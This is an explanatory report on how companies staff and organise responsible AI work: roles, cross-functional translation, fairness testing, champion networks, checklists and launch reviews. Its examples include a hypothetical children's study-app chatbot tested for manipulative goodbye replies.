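Rismani and Moon (2022), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, analysed 79 job advertisements from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviewed 14 people working in responsible AI. They identified seven occupations. The most common was technical researcher, with 24 advertisements for people to develop new methods for problems such as explaining a model's output. Another 14 were for researchers in law, philosophy and social science, 10 for data scientists, 8 for engineers, 7 for managers, and 4 each for directors and policy analysts. Lawyers and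 user researchers do not appear as separate occupations, although the one policy analyst they interviewed was a lawyer and one advertisement was for a designer of user interfaces. The search terms partly explain this, because a search for "AI ethics lead" would miss an ordinary advertisement for a user researcher. All the advertisements were in English and for jobs in North America and Europe.

In September 2026, Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework* for IAPP sorted responsible AI work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance, which means checking that a system meets its requirements. Risk, legal and assurance work have no occupation of their own in Rismani and Moon's earlier list. The field may have shifted from ethics towards compliance, but the terms used to select jobs could explain much of the difference, since Casovan collected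 jobs that mentioned AI governance, while Rismani and Moon searched for ethics and fairness. Casovan also found that many jobs overlapped, and warns that product, legal, engineering and policy teams may duplicate one another's work if nobody has divided it between them.

Large companies can divide the work into specialised roles. Fuelle and Sentinella's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), which IAPP produced with Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software, includes IBM's account of how it does this. IBM has a core team of project managers and specialists in software, law and compliance. Its lawyers study new laws to determine which questions an AI impact assessment must include, and its technical specialists maintain the tool staff use to complete it. Other employees explain the rules to the rest of the company. Fuelle and Sentinella expect smaller organisations to start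 with a senior generalist. The study app's company could do that too, but it would still need to write down which of the seven products the generalist will supply and who will supply the rest.

At frontier developers, some philosophers work on the models themselves. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, was the main author of the constitution the company uses to train its Claude models. At Google DeepMind, the philosopher Iason Gabriel led a long study of the ethics of AI assistants, published in 2024, which covers the relationships people form with them. Chloé Bakalar was OpenAI's head of ethics until she left in August 2026, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*.

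### From a principle to a test

Rismani and Moon's interviewees often described themselves as translators between disciplines. They found that a word like "fairness" or "transparency" meant different things to a statistician and a lawyer. Much of their work was turning a principle into something an engineer could test, or a test result into something a manager could decide on.

Suppose the study app's company has adopted the principle that its chatbot must respect a child's wish to stop talking. An engineer cannot test that principle as written, so the ethicist lists the kinds of reply that would violate it: those that make the child feel guilty for leaving, tempt the child to stay with something they would miss, or ignore the goodbye and ask another question. She also writes an exception for goodbyes that hint at suicide, where the chatbot should respond to the hint and direct the child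 to help.

The user researcher points out that teenagers rarely type "goodbye". They write "gtg" or "mum's shouting", and the ones she worries about do so late at night, after a long conversation. The engineer therefore prepares 500 simulated conversations with endings like these, half of them five messages long and half forty. Two people separately label the chatbot's last reply in each, using the ethicist's definitions. If they often disagree, the definitions are too vague and the ethicist rewrites them.

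The engineer still needs to know how many bad replies are too many. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed had recommended fairness tools to engineers, who responded, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often no law or agreed standard set one. The company has to choose a number and explain why, preferably before anyone sees the results, because afterwards people will be tempted to choose a number the product can pass. Here the team proposes a limit of 1% for both short and long conversations. At that rate, a pupil who used the chatbot once a day would get a bad reply three or four times a year. Whether that is acceptable is a moral judgement, so the executive lead should approve the limit.

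### From a result to a choice

The chatbot presses the pupil to stay in 2 of the 250 short conversations (0.8%) and 20 of the 250 long ones (8%). The engineer would mislead the manager by reporting the overall failure rate of 4.4%, because half of the test conversations are long and very few real ones are.

The company expects pupils to have 100,000 conversations a day, 5,000 of them long. The chatbot would then press a child to stay about 1,160 times a day, with 760 of these replies in short conversations (0.8% of 95,000) and 400 in long ones (8% of 5,000). Although most of the replies would come in short conversations, a pupil who has a long conversation every night would receive one about once a fortnight, compared with about once every four months for a pupil who has one short conversation a day. The user researcher was worried about the pupil who has long conversations every night.

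The programme manager can now give the business manager some options:

| Option | Replies a day that press a child to stay | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Release as planned | About 1,160 | No delay |
| End minors' conversations after 20 messages | About 800, if all of them then behave like the five-message ones | Two days' work, and less time spent in the app |
| Detect goodbyes and answer with a fixed farewell | About 116, if the software detects nine in ten | Two weeks' delay |

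The business manager also needs to know how uncertain these figures are. Two failures in 250 short conversations don't establish that such conversations meet the 1% limit, because the true rate could be almost 3%. Nobody has tested conversations of 20 messages, though the engineer could do that overnight. Simulated teenagers also may not behave like real ones.

Each step of translation also loses part of the principle. The principle was about respecting a child's wish to stop, but the test covers only the chatbot's reply to a goodbye. The chatbot could pass and still send its message after the child has been away for two days. The ethicist should therefore see the final list of options too, since she is most likely to notice what is missing.

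### Who does the translating

In practice, this work often falls to people hired for something else. Deng and colleagues describe several interview and workshop studies in which user experience staff and programme managers coordinated responsible AI work across disciplines. In one study, user experience staff observed how people interacted with language models and turned what they learned into changes that engineers could make. Deng and colleagues also found that specialists often had to work beyond their formal roles, which added to their stress. These studies illustrate how such people come to do this work but cannot establish how often it happens.

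In the job advertisements Rismani and Moon sampled, employers wanted researchers in law, philosophy and social science to liaise and translate between research, product, policy and legal teams. Most advertisements for engineers put little emphasis on communication. Employers who hire this way expect social scientists to learn the engineers' language but don't expect engineers to learn theirs.

Leaving the work out of a job description causes practical problems. The study app's programme manager may spend a third of the week explaining test results, but her own manager will see only that her other projects are late. If she leaves, the company will advertise only for someone who can keep a schedule. Adding a sentence about the work to her job description would cost nothing and would entitle her to spend time on it.

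### Missing skills and unfilled jobs

Technical staff often lack the skills to explain fairness results to colleagues or to understand those results. Deng and colleagues cite numerous studies in which engineers and data scientists had no training in presenting a fairness audit to designers, business managers or compliance staff. In interviews published between 2021 and 2025, people who wanted to use fairness toolkits did not know the difference between common measures such as disparate impact and equal opportunity.

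That difference can reverse a conclusion. Disparate impact compares how often each group receives a good outcome, while equal opportunity compares how often the qualified members of each group receive it. Suppose the study app recommends pupils for advanced maths. Of 100 boys, 50 are ready and the app recommends 45 of them. Of 100 girls, 30 are ready and it recommends 27 of them. The app satisfies equal opportunity because it recommends 90% of the ready pupils in each group. But it recommends girls only 60% as often as boys, which a test for disparate impact would flag. An engineer who does not know what the measures mean cannot explain the conflict. A social scientist would also ask how the school decided that so few girls were ready, which neither measure takes into account.

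Deng and colleagues report that staff trained in ethics, law or design, by contrast, struggle to turn policies into guidance that technical teams can use. Many product managers and compliance staff felt unprepared for this work and found that their management or policy skills did not transfer directly. In workshops, user researchers and product managers planning fairness tests often underestimated the resources needed and the technical limits. Generative AI has added to the difficulty, because user researchers and policy officers find it harder to understand than older systems that sort cases into categories.

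Some employers look for one person with skills in every relevant discipline. The advertisements for researchers in law, philosophy and social science listed some programming and data analysis, as well as knowledge of research methods, regulation and how companies develop AI. Rismani and Moon's interviewees said such people were very hard to recruit. The people who held these jobs had usually specialised in one or two disciplines and learned to work with the others. Few advertisements for managers specified a degree, and those that did mainly specified a technical one, yet most of the five managers in the study had degrees in subjects such as philosophy, media studies or policy. The sample is very small, but an employer who insisted on a technical degree might reject people like those already doing the job. Several of the managers had built teams from people with different backgrounds, which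 seems more realistic than looking for one person with every skill.

Companies most often leave jobs in design, policy and direct work with users unfilled, according to Deng and colleagues. Where these jobs exist, they tend to be insecure. Companies have engineers but usually assign them to building the model, and managers with hiring budgets favour product development. The company behind the study app would probably have someone who could write the 500 test conversations, but it might lack the person who knew that teenagers write "gtg".

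### Who gets the work

Workforce surveys suggest that most companies are giving AI governance work to existing staff. Fuelle and Sentinella report on IAPP's spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories. Only 10 of 671 organisations expected to need no more staff for AI governance in the following year, and the average organisation expected to need 9.8 people. Yet only 8% were recruiting AI governance professionals at the time, rising to 10% among those already working on AI governance.

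The privacy department had main responsibility in 22% of organisations, and legal and compliance in another 22%. IT led in 17%, data governance in 10%, ethics and compliance in 6% and security in 5%. These departments bring useful habits, such as keeping records and assessing risks before a project starts, but they may be less able to judge whether an engineer's test is any good. In a survey published in January 2026 by ISACA, an association of technology auditors and security professionals, 53% of respondents saw skills gaps among privacy staff, most often in technical expertise. A company that hands AI governance to its privacy team may therefore need to assign an engineer to it.

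Fuelle and Sentinella recommend making either privacy or ethics and compliance the lead department, because respondents were more confident of complying with the EU's AI Act where one of these led. The share who were confident was 74% where ethics and compliance led, 67% where privacy led and 36% where IT led, compared with 52% overall. This is weak support for the recommendation. Privacy and compliance staff work on regulation, so they may know the Act better, and confidence about one law is little evidence that products are safe. Organisations where IT led also used AI less, and may have had less reason to prepare.

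The IAPP survey also probably over-represents privacy professionals, and its answers are now more than two years old. The report puts the share of respondents who mentioned a shortage of qualified staff as a problem at 23.5% in its summary but 31% in a chart. Both figures are lower than the 49% who mentioned a poor understanding of AI among existing staff.

### A responsible person or training for everyone

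That last figure might be a reason to train everyone. When Rismani and Moon asked their interviewees how their profession would develop, some expected that everyone in a company would eventually handle the ethical side of their own work, or at least know when to ask for advice. Many others thought companies would continue to need dedicated staff.

The best evidence on a similar choice comes from equal-opportunity programmes. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, studied 708 private US workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They combined employers' workforce reports to the federal government with a survey of which diversity programmes each workplace had adopted, and when. This let them compare the make-up of management at each workplace before and after a programme began, while allowing for lasting differences between workplaces and for national trends.

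Making someone responsible for diversity had the broadest effects. After a workplace set up a diversity committee, the odds that a manager came from a given group rose by about 19% for white women, 27% for black women and 12% for black men. Full-time diversity staff raised these odds by about 11%, 13% and 14%, respectively. Diversity training was among the least effective measures, and was followed by a fall of about 7% in the odds for black women. Training had better results in workplaces that had also made someone responsible for diversity.

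A 27% rise in the odds can be a small change in share. If black women held 2% of management jobs at a workplace, it would bring them to about 2.5%. The study was also observational. Employers chose when to adopt a programme, and one that appointed a committee may have become more serious about diversity in other ways at the same time. Employers reported the adoption dates themselves, sometimes many years later, so some are probably wrong.

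These results may not all apply to AI. A diversity committee can count the women in management every year, but a responsible AI lead has no comparable count of harm. Diversity training mostly tries to change managers' attitudes, and some of them resent it. A course on the difference between two fairness measures teaches engineers a skill they lack, so it may well work better. The finding most likely to apply is that training does more when someone is responsible for the result, because that person will notice whether the engineers use what they learned. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues also observed that practice was more consistent where staff had explicit duties. The study app's company should therefore appoint someone to be responsible before it buys a course for everybody.

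Executives at TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, appoint "data stewards" in each part of the business, who receive special training and help colleagues complete AI impact assessments. TELUS also offers training to all staff and lets any of them join a group that tries to break its AI systems before release. This is the company's own description, given to Fuelle and Sentinella, and it includes no figures on results.

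Creating a title does not settle who is responsible. The security research firm IANS found that 65% of large organisations now have a head of AI security, but that accountability for AI governance remains unsettled (reported in Coker, 2026, *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations*). A head of AI security might reasonably think that someone else should deal with the study app's manipulative goodbyes, since no attacker is involved. The company needs to write down which harms the role covers.

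### Who bears the risk of objecting

Naming a responsible person can also leave that person exposed if the role carries little authority. Ali and colleagues call the people in their study "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to build support for their work without much authority. Product teams were usually friendly and said they wanted to help, but the specialists could seldom require them to do anything, so they relied on personal relationships and allies in middle management. Many colleagues may not have known about them. The researchers also contacted ten product managers at large technology companies, and of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

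This way of working leaves individuals to raise objections at their own risk. Companies judged staff by launches and product metrics, so delaying a release could damage a career. One interviewee, Sam, said that being "very loud about putting more brakes on it" was risky because the normal process did not include it. Another, Dave, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to discover a problem near launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. He said companies put this pressure on people who were often too junior to make such decisions. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were also more likely to feel obliged to speak up. Several mentioned Timnit Gebru, a black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines.

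Ali and colleagues told participants that they wanted to learn about barriers and challenges, which probably encouraged people to talk about bad experiences. The interviews therefore cannot show how often objecting harms a career. They do explain why someone might stay silent even if such harm is rare, since one well-known case can be enough to deter them.

A policy analyst in Rismani and Moon's study said the job required being "brave" and challenging the status quo over a long time. Rismani and Moon also cite a writer who considers bravery the most important quality in an AI ethicist. If a company's safeguards depend on its employees' courage, those employees bear the risk.

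Several changes would move that risk to the organisation. Ali and colleagues' interviewees wanted leaders to require reviews early in development and give specialists the authority to insist on changes before a launch. The researchers also recommend protecting whistleblowers. A few interviewees worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of every project and committee approval for sensitive ones, and they usually viewed this favourably. The study did not test whether such rules protected careers, but the reasoning is sound. If the study app's ethicist has to object to the two-day message uninvited, a week before release, her colleagues may remember her as the person who delayed the product. Requiring her written opinion in the first week would make raising the objection part of her job. A senior manager should also sign the final decision, so that a junior specialist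 who reports a problem does not have to decide alone whether to stop the launch.

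## Organising the daily work between specialists and product teams

An ethicist's written opinion in the first week is useful only if someone on the product team asks for it, reads it and turns it into work for an engineer. Organisation charts and job descriptions rarely show how that happens. Companies arrange this in four main ways, and many use several at once.

| Way of working | Who starts the contact | At what stage | What the product team must deliver |
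|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | The product team | Whenever it notices a problem, often close to release | A question and a short description of the product |
| Specialist lent to a project | The project's manager, with the agreement of the specialist's manager | From an agreed start date to an agreed end date | A written task, access to code, data and meetings, and someone to take over afterwards |
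| Standing partnership | Neither, because they meet regularly | From the first plans until after release | Plans for coming months, test results and early notice of changes |
| Champion network | The champion inside the team | Whenever the champion notices a problem | Some of the champion's working hours, and an answer to each concern |

### Choosing a way of working

Advice on request is the cheapest arrangement, but it mostly reaches teams that already know they need help. *It is currently hodgepodge* (Varanasi and Goyal, 2023) draws on interviews with 23 people who worked on AI at 10 organisations. One of them managed an advisory programme at a large technology company. Some teams came to the programme with a list of possible harms and wanted comments on it. Others had been sent there and had thought little about the subject. A third group had been told to find help but did not know the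 programme existed, and the company's internal web pages directed people to several different places.

Requests also tend to come late. A content designer at a health technology company described asking an experienced colleague for the "bare minimum" her team could do before publishing in a month's time. Sometimes the colleague said the work would take a month or much longer.

Some companies hold office hours, which at least give people a fixed place to go. A typical session lasted 30 minutes and included an expert and an experienced facilitator. In one, colleagues disagreed about how to build features that explained the system's choices and earned users' trust. They needed an example, and half an hour was enough to give them one. The facilitator asked them to imagine a woman who has had a miscarriage and still sees content about babies. Even a good explanation of why she sees it could hurt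 her.

The company could lend the chatbot team a specialist to build the study app's test of 500 simulated conversations. Six weeks of one person's time is 240 hours, enough for 480 half-hour consultations, so the team should be able to keep using the test after the specialist leaves. If nobody can run it on the next version of the chatbot, the loan will have produced only a single result. Before the loan begins, the product team should therefore name the engineer who will take over the test.

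In a standing partnership, a specialist attends the chatbot team's weekly planning meeting, so she sees its plans about as early as an embedded specialist would. If each partnership takes a day a week, the company's four specialists would spend half their time on its ten AI features. A day a week is probably too much for a feature that suggests easier maths exercises. A sensible division would be standing partnerships for the chatbot and anything else that could seriously harm a child, loans for building tests, and office hours for everyone else. No study has compared these arrangements, so the case for this division rests on when each arrangement brings the specialist into the work.

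### Where data scientists and software engineers fail each other

Many AI products are built by two groups, though specialists often refer to both as "the engineers": data scientists, who train and test the model, and software engineers, who build the rest of the product around it. Nahar, Lewis and colleagues (2021) interviewed 45 people at 28 organisations for *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* and found that the two groups often had trouble working together, mainly over requirements, training data and fitting the model into the product.

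Thirteen of the organisations built the model first and the product afterwards. Their data scientists might receive some data and a request for accurate predictions, without learning how anyone would use the predictions. Another 13 started with a product and added a model later. Their product teams sometimes promised the impossible. For example, one project manager wanted to tell customers that the system would produce no false positives. The remaining two organisations developed both together and reported fewer problems, because data scientists could reject unrealistic requirements early. This explanation is plausible, but two organisations are not much evidence for it.

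The most frequent complaints were about training data. One data scientist was expected to build a model from a spreadsheet with 50 rows. Others could not reach anyone who knew what the data meant, or found that a model failed after release because real data differed from the data the product team had supplied.

The groups also used the same words differently. To a data scientist, "performance" may mean accuracy, while many software engineers take it to mean response time. Some data scientists worked alone and found out that the two sides had made different assumptions only when they had to combine their work. Several data scientists considered their job finished once the model was accurate, but in several organisations the product team had no proper plan for testing the complete product. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any data on how the product behaved in use.

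The two groups can easily both miss a responsible AI concern. Only two people on model teams told Nahar and colleagues that they had received fairness requirements, while nine others said fairness was not yet a concern for them. In the study app, one engineer may check the safety filter and another may check that the two-day message arrives on time, but neither will notice that the message restarts a conversation the filter would have ended. A specialist joining the team should ask in the first week who tests the whole product.

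*An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) recommends documents that every role can understand, covering the complete system as well as its parts. Somebody needs time to write them, however, and the paper quotes a member of a team with one software engineer for every four machine-learning scientists, where the engineers had little time to help.

Nahar and colleagues did their interviews before companies began building products on large chatbots. When a company buys its model, as the study app's company does, the divide is between that company and its model supplier.

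### Bridging the gaps between roles

Some employees take it on themselves to connect these groups. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry Practice* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) covers 23 of them at 17 companies. (Deng also led the 2026 review of the field.) The researchers interviewed 17 people and held five workshops with 12, including six of the interviewees. Participants included data scientists, designers, product managers and engineers. All had already worked on fairness with colleagues in other roles, so the study is better evidence of what committed people do than of how many people do it.

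They described several barriers. Data scientists judged a model by its outputs, while designers and product managers knew what worried customers but could not turn those worries into a test. As in other studies, colleagues meant different things by "fairness" and found published guidelines too abstract. One participant realised that some co-workers had never heard of representational harm, which occurs when a system stereotypes, demeans or erases a group of people.

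The researchers call overcoming these barriers "bridging". One product manager turned some of the team's regular all-hands meetings into "co-evaluation meetings", where everyone discussed how the model could fail and what its false positives and false negatives would mean for users. For each stage of development, the product side then set a fairness requirement and the engineers gave instructions for meeting it. A user experience practitioner who ran similar sessions sketched the connections between people's measures as they talked, and reported that colleagues began to use the same terms and work together. These meetings took extra effort to design, and numerical results still tended to count for more than what users had said.

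Others tried to start the conversation earlier. One designer's deck of cards, with a hundred questions about the values in a product, led to useful arguments about what fairness meant for different people. Several participants held hackathons, short events where people build things together, because engineers already enjoyed them. But colleagues did not always see a reason to come back. When one participant scheduled another fairness workshop, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already done that and found the answer.

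A machine-learning engineer at a small consultancy kept getting the same questions about fairness, so she wrote a free crash course in her spare time. The company made it standard reading for new employees. She sometimes had to make several major revisions within a week to keep up with new research, and she and others in her workshop said that leaders usually overlooked such work. As a woman of colour, she also felt uncomfortable lecturing everyone on why fairness should come first.

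Translating abstract concepts into concrete examples brought smaller but useful gains. A data scientist in healthcare worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained fairness measures through real situations, which made data scientists more aware of how their model could harm someone. A product manager added examples to the company's guidelines to show the team what each guideline meant for its product.

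Most companies gave no credit for this bridging work in annual reviews. One research scientist described engineers and data scientists walking out of meetings and leaving others to write down what the team should do. The participants' accounts are good evidence that bridging helped colleagues understand one another, but the study did not measure whether their products became fairer.

### Piggybacking on processes that already exist

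Participants also attached fairness work to things their companies already cared about, a tactic the researchers call "piggybacking". One data scientist had written a checklist to help product teams look for racial bias, but the company rejected it several times. A teammate then suggested adding the questions to the privacy impact assessment, a ten-question form that every team had to complete before launching an AI feature. The data scientist persuaded the privacy team, and the questions were added. Employees elsewhere in the company began to ask how they could work on fairness too.

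The tactic made fairness work depend on someone else's process. The data scientist doubted that this could last and wanted leaders to provide separate resources. Privacy staff may also object to the data a fairness test needs. A programme manager told Varanasi and Goyal that teams often responded to a fairness problem by collecting more demographic data, which created an unexpected privacy problem.

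Everyone who added responsible AI work to existing privacy procedures worked at a company with at least 25,000 employees. Smaller firms may not have such procedures. But California law now requires the study app's company to assess its chatbot's risks to children, and the company could add its own questions about dependence and guilt to that assessment.

Other participants used engineers' respect for numbers. One product manager scored models from 1 to 10, explaining that "Engineers, they just don't like low scores". Another found that a measure of the difference between demographic groups made it much easier to explain to data scientists why fairness work mattered. The product managers and designers who used numbers this way were listened to, but some of them thought the numbers left out much of what fairness meant. The first manager's score was low when a feature came without any fairness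 analysis, so a team could presumably raise it by doing an analysis, whatever the analysis found.

Piggybacking makes most sense as a starting point. Deng and colleagues concluded in 2023 that it can help fairness work survive without support, but that companies eventually have to change what they reward.

### Negotiating conflicting values

People who understand each other may still want different things. For example, the study app's privacy specialist might want the chatbot to delete each conversation after a day, while the user researcher wants it to keep a record that a pupil mentioned self-harm last week. Both are trying to protect the child, so the team can't use a general commitment to responsible AI to decide between them.

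The people Varanasi and Goyal interviewed had faced many such conflicts. An engineer working on virtual reality improved a model's accuracy by leaving out objects with sensitive cultural meanings, including references to LGBTQ people, which made the model less diverse and less fair. A data scientist at a non-profit said that about half of his colleagues believed in one set of values for all products, while the other half vehemently opposed the idea. One company building a street-light system wanted to put high-crime areas first for safety, but its client expected vandals to break the lights there again and preferred to send repairs elsewhere. The client kept its priorities, and the developers dropped the matter.

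Familiar values had an advantage in these discussions. Eighteen of the 23 interviewees were comfortable talking about privacy and security, which often had established procedures and dedicated staff. Three said they gave less priority to values that were abstract and had no benchmark. A team with two months to finish a feature would probably put response time, which engineers know how to measure, ahead of a child's freedom to leave a conversation.

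Some interviewees dealt with this by encouraging disagreement early. One user researcher asked teammates to argue from one another's roles, collected the values they raised, and had the group settle on a small number. Diversity and inclusion caused the most argument, and having to defend these values made people more familiar with them. A facilitator at another organisation wrote controversial opinions into discussion exercises in the voice of the team's own members, so the team would not feel judged by outsiders.

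User researchers also showed colleagues recordings of people struggling with a product. One worried that showing an unusual but moving case could manipulate the team, so she checked whether each story was representative. If the study app's researcher plays a recording of one distressed teenager, she should also say how many of her thirty interviewees described something similar.

These methods reveal conflicts while the team can still change the design. They cannot guarantee a fair result when one side controls the money, as the street-light client did. Specialists also rarely have authority over the product. The interviews are from 2022, and the researchers did not follow the teams to see whether their agreements lasted.

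### Checklists that people can argue over

A shared document can help by giving people with different training the same thing to discuss. A model card, for example, is a standard form that records what a model is for, the data behind it and how well it works. An engineer at a start-up told Varanasi and Goyal that these cards helped people in other roles notice which values had been neglected in a product.

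Checklists can do this too, though many consist of little more than yes-or-no questions. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) developed a different kind with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They began with 14 interviews and a draft list, then held workshops where participants suggested changes and marked which items would be easy or difficult. The checklist covers six stages, from imagining a system to changing it after launch.

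Madaio and colleagues drew on the history of checklists in other fields. After several airline crashes in the 1980s, investigators found that pilots had skipped or combined items they considered redundant. Aircraft manufacturers often wrote the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own ways of working. Structural engineers use checklists partly to make sure that the right people have met and discussed the risks. The researchers thought this was a better model for AI, where nobody can list every danger in advance. Participants in their study believed a checklist could strengthen the position of individual advocates, provided it fitted into the team's existing work and had the company's support.

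Their checklist was deliberately general, so a team has to adapt it. Here is one item from *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024), with an invented version for the study app. The chatbot team has decided to use software that detects a pupil's goodbye and answers with a fixed farewell.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| "Undertake user testing with diverse stakeholders, analyzing results broken down by relevant stakeholder groups" | By the end of week two, the user researcher collects 200 goodbyes from pupils who write in English, 200 from pupils who mix English and Spanish, and 200 from pupils with dyslexia. The engineer reports the share the software detects in each group. If any group is more than ten percentage points below the best, the team fixes the software before release. |

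The adapted item can reveal a problem that an average would hide. Suppose that, of every 1,000 goodbyes, 900 come from pupils who write in English and 100 from pupils who mix languages. The software detects 846 of the first group's goodbyes and 54 of the second's. That is 90% overall, as the team promised, but only 54% for the pupils who mix languages, who will be pressed to stay far more often than their classmates.

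To write the new version, the researcher has to know which pupils write differently, the engineer has to say what the software can record, and someone has to defend the ten-point limit. In Madaio and colleagues' 2024 study, 13 practitioners from seven organisations worked on adapting the checklist. The study found that this process could help a team develop a shared language, but that employers undervalued the work and people disagreed about who should be responsible for it. Three of the four researchers had helped to create the checklist, so they had some reason to hope that adapting it was worthwhile, although they were frank about the burden.

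Adapting an item can also make it too narrow. The original adds that teams should test with users even when a system meets its fairness criteria, because it may cause unexpected harms. The study app's version would catch a missed goodbye but not, for instance, a chatbot that talks down to pupils with dyslexia, so the researcher should also ask pupils an open question about how the chatbot treated them. The new version also has no check for pupils who have dyslexia and mix languages. *AI Fairness Checklist* by Madaio, Stark and colleagues, Microsoft's public copy of the checklist, warns that considering each group separately can hide harms to people who belong to several.

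Copying an adapted document to another product carries a similar risk. Madaio and colleagues describe a team that filled in a form about one dataset and reused its version for a second dataset that seemed similar. The first version had left out sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the second dataset. If the maths-game team wants a checklist, it should start from the general one, not the chatbot team's.

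The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues treats the 2024 study as a sign that practitioners now fit checklists into their daily work. That may be too optimistic, since only three of the 13 participants had used this checklist before the study. The review also reports that teams struggle to keep documents up to date as models change, and that it is often unclear who should do this. Each document therefore needs a named owner and a date for its next revision.

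### How champion networks grow and decay

Champions can spread responsible AI work to teams that the specialists rarely see. If each of the study app's ten product teams gave one member half a day a week for this work, the company would gain the equivalent of one full-time specialist. Every team would also have someone who might question a message that made children feel guilty.

Some networks begin with volunteers. A programme manager at a large technology company told Varanasi and Goyal about "responsible innovation vigilantes", people in different product and research teams who decided that responsible AI should be part of their job. The manager had started as one and now helped the others meet and share their values. In such groups, designers, user researchers and product managers could lead work that engineers and senior managers usually controlled.

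Other people became champions because nobody else would. A product manager at a medium-sized energy company had been reading about responsible AI out of personal interest. When it looked as if new rules were coming, her colleagues did not want the extra work, so it fell to her. Five interviewees said that leading these efforts had been a burden at work. Their companies often treated the work as administrative and gave it little recognition. It also arrived unpredictably, for example when users complained or an academic criticised the product. Two people said that juggling it with their main jobs had led them to give it up.

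Privacy champions face some of the same difficulties. Research by Tahaei and colleagues, cited in the 2023 study by Deng and colleagues, found that privacy champions struggled with competing company priorities and had few tools. Software companies also use champions for security, but a security champion usually has an easier case to make because an engineer can reproduce a security flaw, rate its severity and check that the repair worked. The study app's champion has to persuade colleagues that a friendly message is a problem.

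A network of champions can shrink without anyone deciding to close it. Suppose the study app's company appoints ten champions in January. In spring, three stop coming to meetings because their teams have deadlines. In summer, two move to other teams and one leaves the company, and their managers do not replace them. In December, the internal web page still lists ten names, but only four are active. Those four probably work in teams whose managers already cared most about responsible AI, so the teams that most needed an active champion no longer have one.

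Losing one person can matter a great deal, because in the multinational with more than 50 business units, whether a unit followed central guidance depended heavily on having a local champion. A company can reduce this dependence by making each product manager responsible for naming a replacement, and by lowering the champion's other targets to make room for the half-day the role takes. Champions also need a specialist who answers their questions within a few days. Without that help, the energy company's product manager would still be working out alone which values mattered and what they meant for her product. These remedies follow from what the volunteers said had worn them down, but neither interview study tested them.

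### Signs that collaboration exists only on paper

Specialists may have no effect on the work even if a company has office hours, a champion in every team and a completed checklist for every product. The first clue is often when they become involved. An engineer at a large technology company told Varanasi and Goyal that discussions about values probably happened "above my pay grade", and that management had already chosen the values to build in by the time a project arrived. The study app's company could compare when a specialist first saw the chatbot's plans with when the team settled the design. If the team usually settles the design first, the specialists are commenting on finished work.

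The completed checklists may show that a product team has not worked through the questions itself. If the checklists for the chatbot, the tutor and the maths game have almost identical answers, somebody has probably copied them. If a specialist wrote all the answers, the product team may never have read the questions.

Sometimes the meetings go well but nothing gets done afterwards. The street-light developers' safety proposal ended up in the backlog, the list of work a team intends to do later. If the chatbot team's backlog contains thirty requests from specialists and none has an assigned engineer or a date, the team is in effect refusing them.

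Some teams hold one discussion and consider the subject closed. A workshop participant in the 2023 study complained of colleagues discussing fairness "almost like an empty gesture at the beginning of each season". Relying on one discussion is particularly risky for a chatbot built on another firm's model, because a supplier's update in April could invalidate the conclusions of a January workshop.

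Constant agreement should also make a manager suspicious. If a specialist has attended twenty planning meetings for a teenagers' chatbot without anyone recording a disagreement, the team may have started discussing its difficult plans elsewhere.

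## Building review into product launches

A specialist who attends a team's planning meetings learns only what the team chooses to raise there. A launch review depends less on that choice, because the team cannot release the product without one. It also leaves a record, so someone can later find out what the company knew about the product when it went on sale.

### Seven steps, from plan to release

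Companies combine and order the steps in different ways. For the study app's chatbot, which has six weeks until release, they might look like this:

| Step | When | Who acts | Record that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Week 1 | The product manager | An entry naming the product, its purpose, users, model supplier and owner |
| Sorting by risk | Week 1 | The product manager answers questions, and a specialist checks the answers | The answers, the risk level and any correction |
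| Evidence | Weeks 1 to 3 | The engineer, user researcher, ethicist and lawyer | Test results, interview findings, a legal opinion and a list of likely failures |
| Discussion | Week 4 | Reviewers from each function, with the product team | Written opinions, including disagreements |
| Conditions | Weeks 4 and 5 | Reviewers set them, the product team meets them and somebody else checks | Each condition, with an owner, a deadline and proof |
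| Sign-off | Week 6 | A senior manager | The decision, the reasons and the exact version approved |
| Checks after release | Two weeks and three months later | The product team and a specialist | Actual results beside the predicted ones |

The register has to cover changes to existing products as well as new products. Otherwise the team could release a plain chatbot in spring and add the two-day message in summer as a small change to notifications. The register also records how many launches there were. Without that total, a company that has reviewed 70 launches cannot know whether it missed any.

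Factual questions work better than questions about risk for sorting launches. A manager with a deadline will be tempted to answer no to "Is this feature high-risk?", but a specialist can check the answers to "Can anyone under 18 use it?", "Does it start conversations?" and "Does it remember what users tell it?" If a harmless change is sent to full review, the team loses a few weeks and complains, but if a harmful feature is marked low-risk, nobody may look at it again. A specialist should therefore regularly reread some of the low-risk cases.

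Reviewers should say in the first week what evidence they want, while the team still has time to produce it. SE-ML's *Establish Organizational Structures for Responsible AI Governance*, part of a catalogue of recommended practices for machine-learning teams, suggests a failure mode and effects analysis before high-stakes releases. The team lists each way the system could fail, how likely and harmful that failure is, and what the team has done about it. One entry for the chatbot would be the safety filter missing a pupil's worsening mood in a long conversation.

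Good evidence can lead a team to change a product before anyone meets to discuss it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives an example from MAI-Image-1, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Testers found that a request such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children when the user had not asked for any. The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. An account like this is useful to reviewers because it describes the problem, the change and the drawback.

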